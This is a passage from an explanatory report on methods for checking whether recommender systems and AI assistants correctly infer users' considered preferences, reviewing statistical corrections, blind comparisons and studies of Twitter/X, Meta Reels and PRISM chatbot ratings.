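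r_true = r_observed / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not noise. Researchers can estimate it for the interviews by correlating the first round with the second. For the recommender, they can correlate scores computed from separate halves of each user's log. Half a log gives a noisier score than a whole one, so they have to adjust this correlation upwards. The usual formula, 2r/(1 + r), turns a correlation of 0.54 into a reliability of 0.70 for the full log. If the interviews have a reliability of 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.45 / √(0.70 × 0.80), or about 0.60.

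That figure estimates how closely the recommender's score would track people's preferences if neither measure contained noise. It suits a researcher who wants to know whether the two are related at all, but it overstates the recommender's performance, because users get the feed that the noisy score produces. To evaluate the recommender, researchers should correct only for noise in the interviews, which gives 0.45 / √0.80, or about 0.50.

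The correction also misleads when its assumptions fail. If the friend from the opening case had given an interview during the two anxious weeks, the same worry would have affected both the log and the answers, and the correction would magnify their partly accidental agreement. If people changed their minds between interviews for good reasons, the formula would treat that real change as noise and raise the result too far. The correction also misses biases that people repeat. Someone who exaggerates their love of documentaries at both interviews looks reliable, so the exaggeration remains.

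Very low reliabilities can push the corrected correlation above 1, which is impossible. With reliabilities of 0.30 and 0.40 instead of 0.70 and 0.80, the same observed correlation of 0.45 becomes 1.30. Dividing also widens the confidence interval. With 200 users, the 95% interval around 0.45 runs from about 0.33 to 0.55. After the full correction, it runs from 0.44 to 0.74, even if we treat the reliabilities as known exactly. Researchers should therefore always publish both the uncorrected and corrected figures.

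### Normalised accuracy

When people choose among fixed answers, researchers often use a simpler adjustment called normalised accuracy. They divide how often the system matches a person's answers by how often the person repeats those answers on another occasion.

The best-known figure of this kind is 85%. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model each person's full transcript and told it to answer as that person. The test included 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes and behaviour, which the participants answered twice, two weeks apart. The model's answers matched 68.85% of people's first answers, and people's own second answers matched 81.25%, which gives a ratio of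 0.85.

Other researchers still quote that number, as *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) does in its review of earlier work. Readers can easily misread it to mean that the model got 85% of answers right, or that it learned 85% of what there was to know about each person. The second mistake is more serious because much of the score may have nothing to do with the person.

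### What a pooled model already gets right

Suppose people match their own earlier answers 80% of the time, a system matches them 68%, and a pooled model with no information about the individual matches them 64%.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 64% | 0.80 | 0 |
| System | 68% | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| The person's own earlier answers | 80% | 1.00 | 1 |

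The system's 0.85 is less impressive given that the pooled model scores 0.80. The system's inferences about individuals added 4 percentage points out of a possible 16.

Economists call this share "completeness". *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) used the word for how close a theory comes to the best performance achievable, which depends on separating the errors a better theory could fix from those that no theory could fix with the same information. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) also defines it as a ratio. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, writes it in terms of error rates:

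completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

In the example, that is (36 − 32) / (36 − 20) = 0.25. Accuracy alone doesn't show this because some fields are more predictable than others. As *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* points out, known features predict the movements of planets well but leave most of the variation in stock prices unexplained, so an error rate that is poor in astronomy could be excellent in finance.

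A system can sometimes predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do, because those earlier answers contain noise too. Suppose a person answering two-option questions gives their usual answer with probability p each time. They agree with themselves p² + (1 − p)² of the time, which is 80% when p is about 0.89. A system that always predicted their usual answer would be right 89% of the time. But someone who is completely settled on 60% of the questions and tosses a coin on the rest also agrees with themselves 80% of the time, and no system could do better than 80% for that person. The highest accuracy a system could reach in the example is therefore between 80% and 89%, and the system closed between 16% and 25% of the gap.

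The baseline should be the best pooled model researchers can build, because a weak one makes personal inference look better than it is. In Chen and colleagues' data, for example, improving the pooled model raised accuracy more than adding any personal information did.

Park and colleagues' own results look better by this measure than the invented ones. The 2026 revision of their paper uses a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and includes a pooled baseline, which always gives the most common answer to each question and matches 59.3% of people's answers. The simulations match 69.4% when they use the interviews, and 72.8% when they also use people's other survey answers. People match 79.5% of their own answers. The simulations therefore closed half the gap with the interviews alone and two-thirds with both sources. Normalised accuracy with the interviews alone is 0.87, hardly different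 from the 0.85 of the invented system that closed only a quarter of the gap.

The advantage disappeared when people played economic games for money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 both for the interview simulations and for guessing the sample average for everyone. People's second choices differed from their first by 0.21. A model that Park and colleagues trained further on participants' interviews and answers closed more than half of that gap, with an error of 0.24, by giving nearly everyone the same answer. That answer was a better single guess than the sample average, but the model captured little about how individuals differ.

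Inferences can also correlate well with the reference measure but differ from it in size. For personality traits, simulations of people based on interviews and on survey answers had almost the same correlation with people's real scores (0.83 and 0.82). Yet on a five-point scale, the interview simulations were off by 0.57 and the survey simulations by 0.49, while guessing the average was off by 0.65. A recommender could rank its users correctly by their interest in true crime while giving all of them twice as much as they want. A check should therefore report the size of the errors as well as the correlation.

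### Testing whether the inference is about this person

If a system has learned something about the driver in particular, its profile of him should predict his answers better than it predicts someone else's. Researchers can test this by scoring every user's answers against that user's own profile, then assigning the profiles to users at random and scoring the answers again. They can repeat the random assignment 1,000 times to see how often a wrong assignment does as well as the right one. If the right one scores 68% and the wrong ones average 67%, the profiles contain little that is specific to each user.

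Chen and colleagues ran this test on people's stated priorities. With the text measures, the correct pairing was not reliably better than random ones (p = 0.17). They also swapped the qualities, testing for instance whether caring about one quality predicted liking models that were strong on another. The average coefficient fell from 0.93 with the correct pairing to −0.06, which suggests that their positive result wasn't simply due to some people liking good answers more.

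A system can pass a random-swap test by knowing only a user's age and country. A harder test swaps profiles between people who match on such details. Park and colleagues made a similar comparison, between each simulation and a generic one that had no information about the person. Simulations that knew only a person's demographic details agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Simulations that had interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73%.

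All these tests require questions that the system hasn't seen answered. The usual safeguard, as Liang describes it, is to fit a model on one part of the data and test it on another. Removing the exact questions is not enough for a check on preferences. If the driver has told an assistant that he hates celebrity gossip, a question about celebrity gossip tests the assistant's memory rather than its inference. Even after Park and colleagues removed duplicate questions, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

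Researchers can hold out whole topics, or everything after a certain date, depending on how the system will use the inference. This choice can change the result. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, a specialised model predicted national populations' answers to held-out questions from familiar surveys with 12% less error than a statistical model using demographics. On new questions, it did worse than two general-purpose language models that had seen only a few examples.

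### Letting users choose without knowing the source

Researchers can test whether the remaining errors matter to users, which agreement rates don't measure. They can build one feed from the inferred preference, one from the considered preference and one from the pooled model, then let each user choose without knowing which is which. If users can't tell the first two apart, the disagreement may be too small to be worth fixing. If they like the pooled feed as much as the inferred one, the personal inference adds nothing they notice.

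In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 returning PRISM participants each typed a request, saw replies from four chatbots in random positions and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four and ranked them. One model had learned from the participant's own earlier ratings, another had learned from everyone's ratings together, a third had received a description of the participant, and the fourth was generic. The test was blind, so participants could not favour a model because they knew it was personalised.

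Participants favoured longer replies. Each extra 100 characters in a reply multiplied the odds of a participant picking it by 1.57, and the models differed in how much they wrote. Researchers should match the options on features such as length or adjust for them afterwards, as Kirk and colleagues did.

When people choose between feeds without knowing how each was built, they choose quickly, so their choices may not match what they want on reflection. A driver who stays up late clicking on posts may at first choose a feed built from those clicks for the same reason he stayed up. Researchers can let people use each feed for a week before choosing, and ask them again some days later.

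### Which users the result covers

Researchers should break the results down by age, language, amount of use and anything else that might affect the inference. They should also fit a separate pooled model and compute a separate ceiling for each group. In Park and colleagues' study, the accuracy of simulations using interviews and surveys differed by 5.2 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted political groups, compared with 7.9 points for simulations using only demographic details. How consistently people answered also differed by 5.2 points across political groups, so the 5.2-point gap in accuracy may reflect that difference rather than bias.

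Groups should reflect temporary circumstances as well as fixed traits. One group could be people whose behaviour has recently changed, like the worried friend.

People who agree to take part may also differ from those who don't. Suppose half of a platform's users are light users and half are heavy. The system is right about 75% of light users' preferences and 55% of heavy users'. If 40% of light users complete the check but only 10% of heavy users do, the unweighted result is 71%, but the average across all users is 65%. Researchers can fix this by giving each heavy user's answers four times the weight of each light user's. Platforms such as Meta weight their user surveys for the same reason.

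Weights can correct only for differences that the researchers have recorded. If heavy users who distrust the platform refuse to take part, the remaining heavy users will represent them in the results, and will probably make the system look better than it is. About a third of the original 1,500 PRISM participants took part in the follow-up, and no weighting can establish what the others would have preferred. None of these tests can detect whether users agree with the system because it has influenced them.

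### Why "Does this profile describe you?" is weak evidence

Showing people their profiles and asking whether they are accurate is the quickest check, but psychologists have long known that it works badly. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, what they believed were individual descriptions of their personalities. They all received the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Only five students rated the description below 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true.

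Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The "Barnum Effect" in Personality Assessment*, reviewed the research and noted that people aren't necessarily foolish to accept such descriptions, since many of the statements are true of almost everyone. People also accept flattering descriptions more readily, and most studies found that they rate a general description as more accurate if they believe it was written specifically for them. An AI system's profile of a user is likely to be flattering, and the user is likely to believe it was written specifically for them. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that people found made-up AI predictions about themselves more valid and more personalised when the predictions were positive.

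Most users of a video app would agree with the statement "You like to learn new things but sometimes just want to relax", but it would be useless for choosing their videos. In one study that Dickson and Kelly describe, people rated generic descriptions as more accurate than genuine ones but less individual. Users should therefore be asked whether a statement is more true of them than of other people, as well as whether it is true. Forer found that overall ratings misled more than judgements of single statements. One student accepted only 5 of the 13 statements but still gave the test 4 out of 5.

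Having people pick their own profile from a set is better still. With five profiles, guessing succeeds 20% of the time, so about 10 people in 50 would choose correctly by luck. Luck would be an unlikely explanation for 16 or more correct choices, because guessing would produce that many only about 3% of the time. The researchers first have to remove giveaways such as a home town or a job. They should also take the other four profiles from similar people, or users will succeed by ruling out obvious mismatches. A correct choice shows that the profile contains something distinctive about the user, but parts of it may still be wrong.

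### Why simulated users can't replace people

Developers often test personalisation on language models that simulate users, to avoid the cost of studying real people. But a simulated user's preference is itself inferred, so comparing it with a recommender's inference would compare one guess with another. The two could agree because both rely on what is popular.

Kirk and colleagues tested such simulations by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o in place of each participant. They gave the model the person's demographic details and the person's own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. Across all participants, the simulations reproduced people's preferences among the four chatbots almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but they did much worse for individuals.

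| Who or what ranked the chatbots | Picked the person's favourite |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Simulated user holding its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Simulated user reading the person's real conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings, converted to a ranking | 68.8% |

The simulated users closed 17% and 34% of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency. Those that read the real conversations also reversed the order of the top two chatbots. People had slightly preferred the chatbot trained on their own ratings to the one trained on everyone's, so a developer relying on these simulations would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether personal data helped. Position in the list also had a large effect on simulated users that held their own conversations, which ranked the first chatbot best 44.9% of the time and the last one best 7.2% of the time. For people,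 the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%.

GPT-4o was an old model by then, and Kirk and colleagues point out that more advanced methods of simulation exist. But newer models don't automatically solve the problem. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) simulated 29 real tests in which 2,073 people had chosen between designs for websites, apps and similar products. GPT-4.1 picked the same overall winner as people in 53% of the 78 tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in 65%, but Kuric and colleagues found no significant improvement on their other measures, and adding detail about the participants made little difference. All three work for UXtweak, which has a commercial interest in the result because its platform runs such tests with human participants.

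Park and colleagues' simulations are much closer to the people they represent, but each one requires a two-hour interview, and anyone who has interviewed the users could ask them the questions directly. The simulations are also based on what people said in that interview, so they can't show how those people would revise their views after learning new facts or waiting a month.

Simulated users are useful when researchers need to know the right answer in advance. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants could remember how users like to be helped, for example whether to ask before sending a message. Its four simulated users were based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. The researchers took the users' preferences from the scripts, filled in those the scripts left open, and changed five per user during the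 test. The test can reveal when an assistant fails to update its memory, but not whether it infers real people's preferences correctly, because the users are fictional.

Researchers can also test questions on simulations before giving them to people, but they should not use simulations to decide how many people to recruit. In five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated with both people and simulations, even the simulations that used interviews and survey answers overestimated the effects, typically by a factor of 4.9. A team that used such simulations to predict how much a disclosure would change people's choices would probably recruit far too few participants to detect the real change.

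## What checks of recommender systems have found

Platforms rarely let outsiders see what they have inferred about a user, so most independent checks examine the feed instead. Researchers collect the posts that a platform ranks highly for someone and compare them with what that person says they want. When the two don't match, the platform may have misjudged the user, or it may have judged the user correctly but ranked posts by something else, such as how many replies they would attract. None of the studies below uses a fully considered preference as its standard, though some come closer than others.

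### Whether people want the posts at the top

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, checked Twitter, now X, in February 2023. Twitter ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them in any of ten ways, such as replying or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The 806 participants, all in the United States, installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter had picked for them. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, using Twitter's data interface. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter.

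The recent tweets are a useful baseline because they came from accounts participants had chosen themselves. A ranking based on good inferences should do better than a list sorted only by time. Overall, participants rated Twitter's picks only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent tweets. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen pick would get a better rating than a randomly chosen recent tweet about 52% of the time. Among political tweets, participants rated the picks 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent tweets, so a pick would get the better rating about 45% of the time.

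Participants also judged the writers of the political tweets picked by the ranking to be 0.75 standard deviations angrier than those of the recent political tweets, and felt 0.37 standard deviations angrier themselves. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, even though its political picks were a poor match for what users said they wanted to see.

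Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. It had less anger and fewer partisan tweets than Twitter's own timeline, but nearly all of the drop in partisan tweets came from removing tweets by people on the side the reader opposed. It had fewer tweets attacking the reader's own side but about as many attacking the other side. Participants apparently minded hostility mostly when it was aimed at their own side.

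This result depends partly on how the researchers broke ties. Each tweet could only score 1, 0 or −1, so many tied, and the researchers ordered those at random. When they broke ties against tweets hostile to political opponents, hostility fell sharply and readers didn't see more tweets from their own side. The small pool of tweets also matters. Ranking by engagement had supplied about half of them, and polite tweets from the other side may have been too rare for anyone to pick.

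Feeds might remain somewhat one-sided even if users had a better selection of posts to choose from and reflected more on their choices. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook in which ranking by stated preferences, unlike ranking by engagement, reduced how much people saw of their own racial or religious group. They suggest that political loyalty may be less automatic than racial or religious bias. If so, a feed based on considered preferences could still leave out posts from the other political side, and a platform that wanted to include them would need a reason other than its users' preferences.

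The survey question came fairly close to a considered preference in one respect, because it asked what people wanted Twitter to show them in general. That is more like Railton's question about what to want for one's ordinary self than a question about whether a tweet was enjoyable. But participants learned no new facts, gave up nothing by answering yes, and judged each of about twenty tweets only once. They were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than American Twitter users overall.

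### Which behaviour leads the ranking astray

Some of the things people do with a post may be better evidence of what they want than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied this by comparing X's ranking with what its users care about in general. In September and October 2024, 715 American users rated 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition and societal security. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made X more likely to promote posts from followed accounts into a user's "For You" feed.

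The table gives average rank correlations with users' own values. A correlation of 1 means the two lists have the values in the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed.

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from accounts they follow | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| Values that X's ranking promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
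| Values in posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that share their values, and like and repost posts that do too. But when X ranks posts from those accounts, it tends to promote the ones that express different values. Across all users, the correlation between their values and those in the promoted posts is −0.15. The ranking favours posts about following rules, security and tradition, and demotes posts about caring and dependability.

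X has given replies a lot of weight, although people may reply to a post because it angers them. According to documentation from 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Suppose a charity's post has a 10% chance of getting a like from a user and a 0.1% chance of getting a reply. With weights of 1 and 27, it scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.127. An infuriating post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.29 and ranks higher. If the user does reply, X has more reason to pick similar posts next time. Even if all four probabilities were accurate, it would be a mistake to treat an angry reply as a wish for more such posts.

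This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had value labels for only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally. They also found that the posts with the most engagement across the platform expressed values closer to those of Republicans, which could explain some of the party gap even if Democrats weren't replying angrily.

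In a replication, the correlation for promoted values was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. This supports the difference between the parties, but not the claim that X promotes values contrary to Republicans' own. Stanford HAI's news account, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), goes beyond the paper when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts matched people's values in both parties.

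Participants underestimated the mismatch. On average, both Democrats and Republicans thought X promoted values slightly similar to their own. Asking users whether their feed reflects their values would have given X a better result than the measurements did.

But a person's values differ from their preferences about posts. Someone who cares about security needn't want crime news every day, and someone who cares about kindness may want to read about cruelty in nursing homes. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with chatbot answers. People's stated priorities seemed unrelated to their ratings until the researchers measured the answers' qualities differently.

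Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, got closer to the preferences people hold on reflection by giving them sliders for the values they wanted their feed to reflect. They compared the order of posts in these feeds with the order in engagement-ranked feeds using Kendall's τ, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order. The average was 0.06, which means that about 53% of pairs were in the same order in both feeds, compared with 50% expected by chance. For individual feeds, the share ranged from about 22% to 84%. People could recognise the effect of their settings 72.6% of the time when they had set one value and 61.5% when they had set several. The second figure is still better than chance, but suggests people find it hard to judge whether a feed reflects a complicated set of wishes.

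### Asking about one video at a time

A platform can check its own inferences more directly because it can see them. In January 2026, Meta described a survey for Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos. Each day, the company picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the user how well the video they have just seen matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It converts the ratings into yes or no and uses them to test both its older rules of thumb for predicting interest and a model it trained on survey answers.

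Press accounts report either 63.2% or more than 70% for the new model. According to Meta's figures, the first number is precision, and the second is presumably accuracy.

| Measure | What it means | Older rules | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of videos predicted to match that users said did match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Share of videos users said matched that the system had predicted | 45.4% | 66.1% |
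| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

These figures also imply that users said yes to about 39% of the videos. For every 100 matching videos, the older rules missed 54.6 and wrongly picked another 48.6, about 103 errors in all. They made 405 errors per 1,000 videos, so about 390 of every 1,000 must have matched. The new model's figures lead to the same percentage. A system that always answered "no match" would be useless for choosing videos, yet it would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the older rules. Their accuracy of 59.5% therefore makes them sound much better than they were. They still did better than picking at random, since 48% of their picks matched instead of 39%.

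The new model beats always answering "no" by about 11 percentage points. How large a gain that is depends on how consistently people would rate the same video twice. If they would repeat their yes or no 80% of the time, the model has closed more than half of the gap between always answering "no" and people's own consistency, but if they would repeat it 95% of the time, it has closed only about a third. Part of the gain may also come from predicting which videos most people like, because always answering "no" is a very weak pooled model.

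Meta then tested the new model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. But Meta wrote the survey, trained the model on the answers and used the same survey to judge it, so the model could have become better at earning high ratings without getting better at finding what people would want after thinking about it.

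The survey measures interest right after the video ends. At midnight, the bus driver could honestly answer that a true-crime video matches his interests very well, and the worried friend could have said the same about a video on biopsies. Neither answer shows whether the person is glad to have watched or wants more tomorrow. The survey can therefore detect when a platform mistakes curiosity about an attention-grabbing thumbnail for interest in the subject, but not when the platform identifies a real interest that it shouldn't feed.

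Platforms now commonly ask users about single items. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts, discussing seven major platforms at a workshop, agreed that many platforms predict users' answers to such questions and include the predictions in their rankings. The experts also agreed that using these predictions can keep users coming back. The main practical limit is that survey answers are much scarcer than clicks and views, so a platform has to estimate the answers for nearly every video and nearly every user.

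More answers about single items still wouldn't show what a person wants from a whole feed. The driver may say yes to each of ten true-crime videos and still not want ten in a row. A feed can also be balanced between two political sides in a way that no single post can.

### Judging a whole feed

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied whole feeds with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. They first measured participants' behaviour by giving them one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then measured participants' wishes by asking them to divide ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but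 they didn't interact with high-quality sources more.

The coins make this one of the few checks with a real trade-off, because a coin given to one post can't be given to another. The measure of behaviour is much weaker. People spent one minute on a mock feed with a visible timer, which is unlike an evening on a phone. The two tasks also used different posts, so some people may have reacted to a particular headline.

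The researchers counted a gap when someone interacted with low-quality news but gave that kind of content no more than one coin. They interviewed only people with a gap, so the interviews can't show how common gaps are. Screening found a gap in 34 of 38 people, but that rate can't be generalized because a single interaction could be enough to count and the participants were a small group of heavy social media users recruited online.

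In the interviews, each participant built a news feed for one of three imagined people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They picked and ordered posts from a set of 15 and explained their reasons. They then compared their feed with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. Their feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top, and most participants found them more satisfying.

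That last judgement is less convincing because participants knew which feed was their own. The engagement feed was also the same for everyone and used no information about the imagined reader, so the comparison tested popularity rather than a platform's inference about a person.

The result on politics differs from the one on Twitter. Participants' feeds leaned left, but they mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement feed did, and many participants did this deliberately. One put Fox News next to CNN so that the imagined reader wouldn't get only one kind of content. Perhaps people value balance but can't express this when they judge posts one at a time. Or perhaps they find it easier to recommend the other side's news to somebody else than to read it themselves. Kim and colleagues used imagined readers so that participants would feel less pressure to look good,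 but the resulting feeds show what people think somebody should see, which may not be what they would want for themselves. Asking participants to build their own feeds and then use them for a week could help decide between the two explanations.

Of the four participants whose feeds resembled the engagement feed, two had approached the task as a company would, trying to keep the reader on the site. The other two wanted a trustworthy and educational feed but chose attention-grabbing posts because they didn't know which news outlets were reliable. Someone looking only at their choices would conclude that they wanted sensational news, so a check needs to give participants the relevant facts before they choose.

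### Predicting choices from what people write

Clicks don't show why a user chose an item, so written descriptions might be a better basis for inferring what people want. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared three ways to represent a user's preferences: the standard record of items the user has interacted with, a free-form text describing the user's preferences, and a table of features that a language model extracts from that text.

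When a user had little history, predictions from text were substantially better than those from collaborative filtering, the usual method of finding people with similar records. They remained competitive as the history grew, and combining all three representations worked best. The short table preserved most of the text's useful information. Cruz and colleagues argue that people have preferences about the features of items rather than the items themselves, which would explain why a few sentences can be informative.

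A system can get better at predicting what people do without finding what they endorse. Suppose a user writes, "I put on true crime when I can't sleep, and I always regret it." A good predictor will use the first half of this sentence to recommend true crime at one in the morning, and the recommendation counts as a success if the user watches. A check on considered preferences needs the second half, but a model that learns only to predict behaviour gains little from using it.

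Researchers could test for endorsement by finding users whose texts express a regret or ambition that conflicts with their behaviour, then having the system predict what those users choose and, separately, what they endorse after a second interview. A system that has learned only their behaviour should do well on the first task and badly on the second. Readable features would help because users can correct "likes crime stories" but not a row of numbers.

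### The case for trusting engagement

Defenders of engagement can argue that what people watch is better evidence of their preferences than what they say. Watching a video takes time that the viewer could have spent on something else, whereas telling a researcher that one prefers serious news takes no effort and makes a good impression. In a 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 Americans, reported in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), moving people from a chronological feed to X's algorithmic one for seven weeks increased their engagement. Since people can close an app whenever they like, one might expect them to use it less if the algorithm were mostly wrong about what they want. However, participants' political opinions also shifted, so some of that engagement may have come from interests that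 the feed itself encouraged.

The critics' own studies give some support to using engagement as evidence of what users want. Twitter users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall and felt a little happier after reading them, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. On X, the posts that people liked and reposted matched their values about as well as the accounts they followed did. If only some behaviour is good evidence of what users want, a platform can give that behaviour more weight and still use engagement.

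Meta's results are the strongest evidence for this view. Its new model estimates how a user would answer the survey, mostly without asking them. It bases the estimate on the main ranking system's existing predictions, such as whether someone will finish or like a video, and on information about the user's behaviour and the video. The older rules performed poorly, but the new model did considerably better with largely the same kind of data. Engagement then rose along with satisfaction, so the two did not conflict on Reels at that point.

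Another question is why the preferences users hold on reflection should take priority. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports experiments in which people were more likely to choose recommendations based on what they actually wanted than ones based on what they ideally wanted, and enjoyed them more. A defender of engagement can argue that enjoyment is a real benefit, and that an ideal preference may be little more than an idea of the sort of person one would like to be. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubt that a rational self is hidden behind people's choices, which lends some support to this argument.

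But the same people felt that the recommendations based on their ideals were more helpful and made better use of their time, and they were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. This weakens the argument from cost, since paying takes money and coming back takes time. Research on hypothetical bias shows that what people say they would pay differs from what they do pay, so the experiments don't prove that a service based on ideals would keep more customers. They do show that people can choose something and enjoy it, and still think soon afterwards that something else would have been better.

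Rising engagement and satisfaction at Meta don't settle whether its recommendations match the preferences users hold on reflection. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, engagement and value can rise together for a while before they diverge. Users' freedom to close the app is also weaker evidence than it seems that their use reflects those preferences, because people in the Digital Addiction experiment turned down money to keep limits on their own use.

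The most defensible view is therefore that behaviour contains a lot of information about what people want, probably more than any survey could collect, but that a platform needs other evidence to decide how much each kind of behaviour should count. Platforms now usually get this evidence by asking users a quick question about a single item. Considered preferences could serve the same purpose, though for fewer users.

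### How far these checks reach

The best-supported finding, from a large preregistered study, is that ranking by engagement serves people's stated wishes less well for politics than for other subjects. The comparison of values on X is consistent with this, at least for Democrats. Both studies used American participants and feeds from 2023 and 2024. X has since released new ranking code, so the finding may not hold for its current version, and there is little reason to assume that it holds for music, shopping or recipes.

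None of the studies measured how often people would contradict their own answers. Such random inconsistency can help explain why X's engagement ranking was almost unrelated to the feeds based on users' chosen values, but it can't explain a clearly negative correlation, such as the one for Democrats on X, or the lower ratings for the political posts Twitter picked. Those results must have a consistent cause, whether in the ranking or in how people answer.

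The standards used in these checks also leave out most of what makes a preference considered. Only the ten-coin exercise required people to give up one kind of post to get more of another. No study told participants about a delayed consequence, such as how many posts viewers later regret, and then gave them time to revise their answers. A platform that does well on these checks has shown that it can find what interests people, as the bus driver's feed does, or what they will say they want to see.

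These researchers could run a more demanding check with the methods they already use. They could take posts that rank high on engagement and low on stated preference, tell users what earlier viewers thought of similar posts a day after seeing them, and have the users build their own feeds, where including a post means giving up something else they like. The same users would build their feeds again a month later. A few hundred people would be enough to show whether the political gap on Twitter grows, shrinks or disappears once people know more and have had time to think.

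## What checks of AI assistants have found

People can tell an AI assistant what they want in words, which a recommendation feed rarely lets them do. A user can write "keep it short" or "tell me if I'm wrong", and researchers can see whether the same user then favors short or critical answers. Assistants also learn more from ratings and conversation than from clicks and watch time.

People can tell whether a video was dull as soon as it ends, but they often can't judge a chatbot's answer until they have used it. Someone who takes its advice on how to resign may not find out for weeks whether the advice was any good. Ratings given on the spot miss what people learn later, and BITE's participants changed some of their ratings within days.

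### What people say matters and what they reward

In PRISM, participants used sliders to say how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them, then rated up to four answers to each opening request. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these ratings. People's stated priorities matched their ratings when each quality was measured by other participants' impressions, but not when it was measured by counts of words and phrases.

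Length, which the sliders didn't cover, was the feature most strongly associated with ratings. Among answers to the same request, an answer one standard deviation longer than another got 5.56 more points out of 100. Relevance to the request had the strongest association of the seven text measures designed to match the sliders, at 3.69 points.

People may have little insight into their own tastes, saying they want facts but rewarding length without realising it. The reasons they gave for their choices fit this explanation. People who said they chose an answer for a certain quality usually also rated it highly on that quality (a standardised association of 0.55), but their reasons had almost no relation to the answer's length (0.045).

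Alternatively, the researchers may have measured the wrong things. Their count of numbers and capitalised words hardly predicted whether participants found an answer factual (0.01), and length predicted it somewhat better (0.09). Readers who want facts may reasonably expect more of them in a longer answer, in which case they can reward length without misunderstanding their own preferences. If this fully explained the result, people who put facts first should reward length more than others do. Chen and colleagues did not detect this difference, but they could easily have missed it because length predicted perceived factuality so weakly.

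Participants' written comments suggest that they knew more about their tastes than the sliders showed. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. The estimate implies that someone who asked for brevity in all their other conversations would not reward length at all, since 5.56 − 6.16 is slightly below zero. This is an extrapolation, because the software that searched the comments found at least one such request from only 7% of participants. The software also missed most of the requests that a human reader noticed.

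Poor measurement therefore probably explains part of the mismatch, and poor self-knowledge may explain some too. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask people beforehand how much they value factual answers and how long they want answers to be, then have independent readers judge how factual each answer is.

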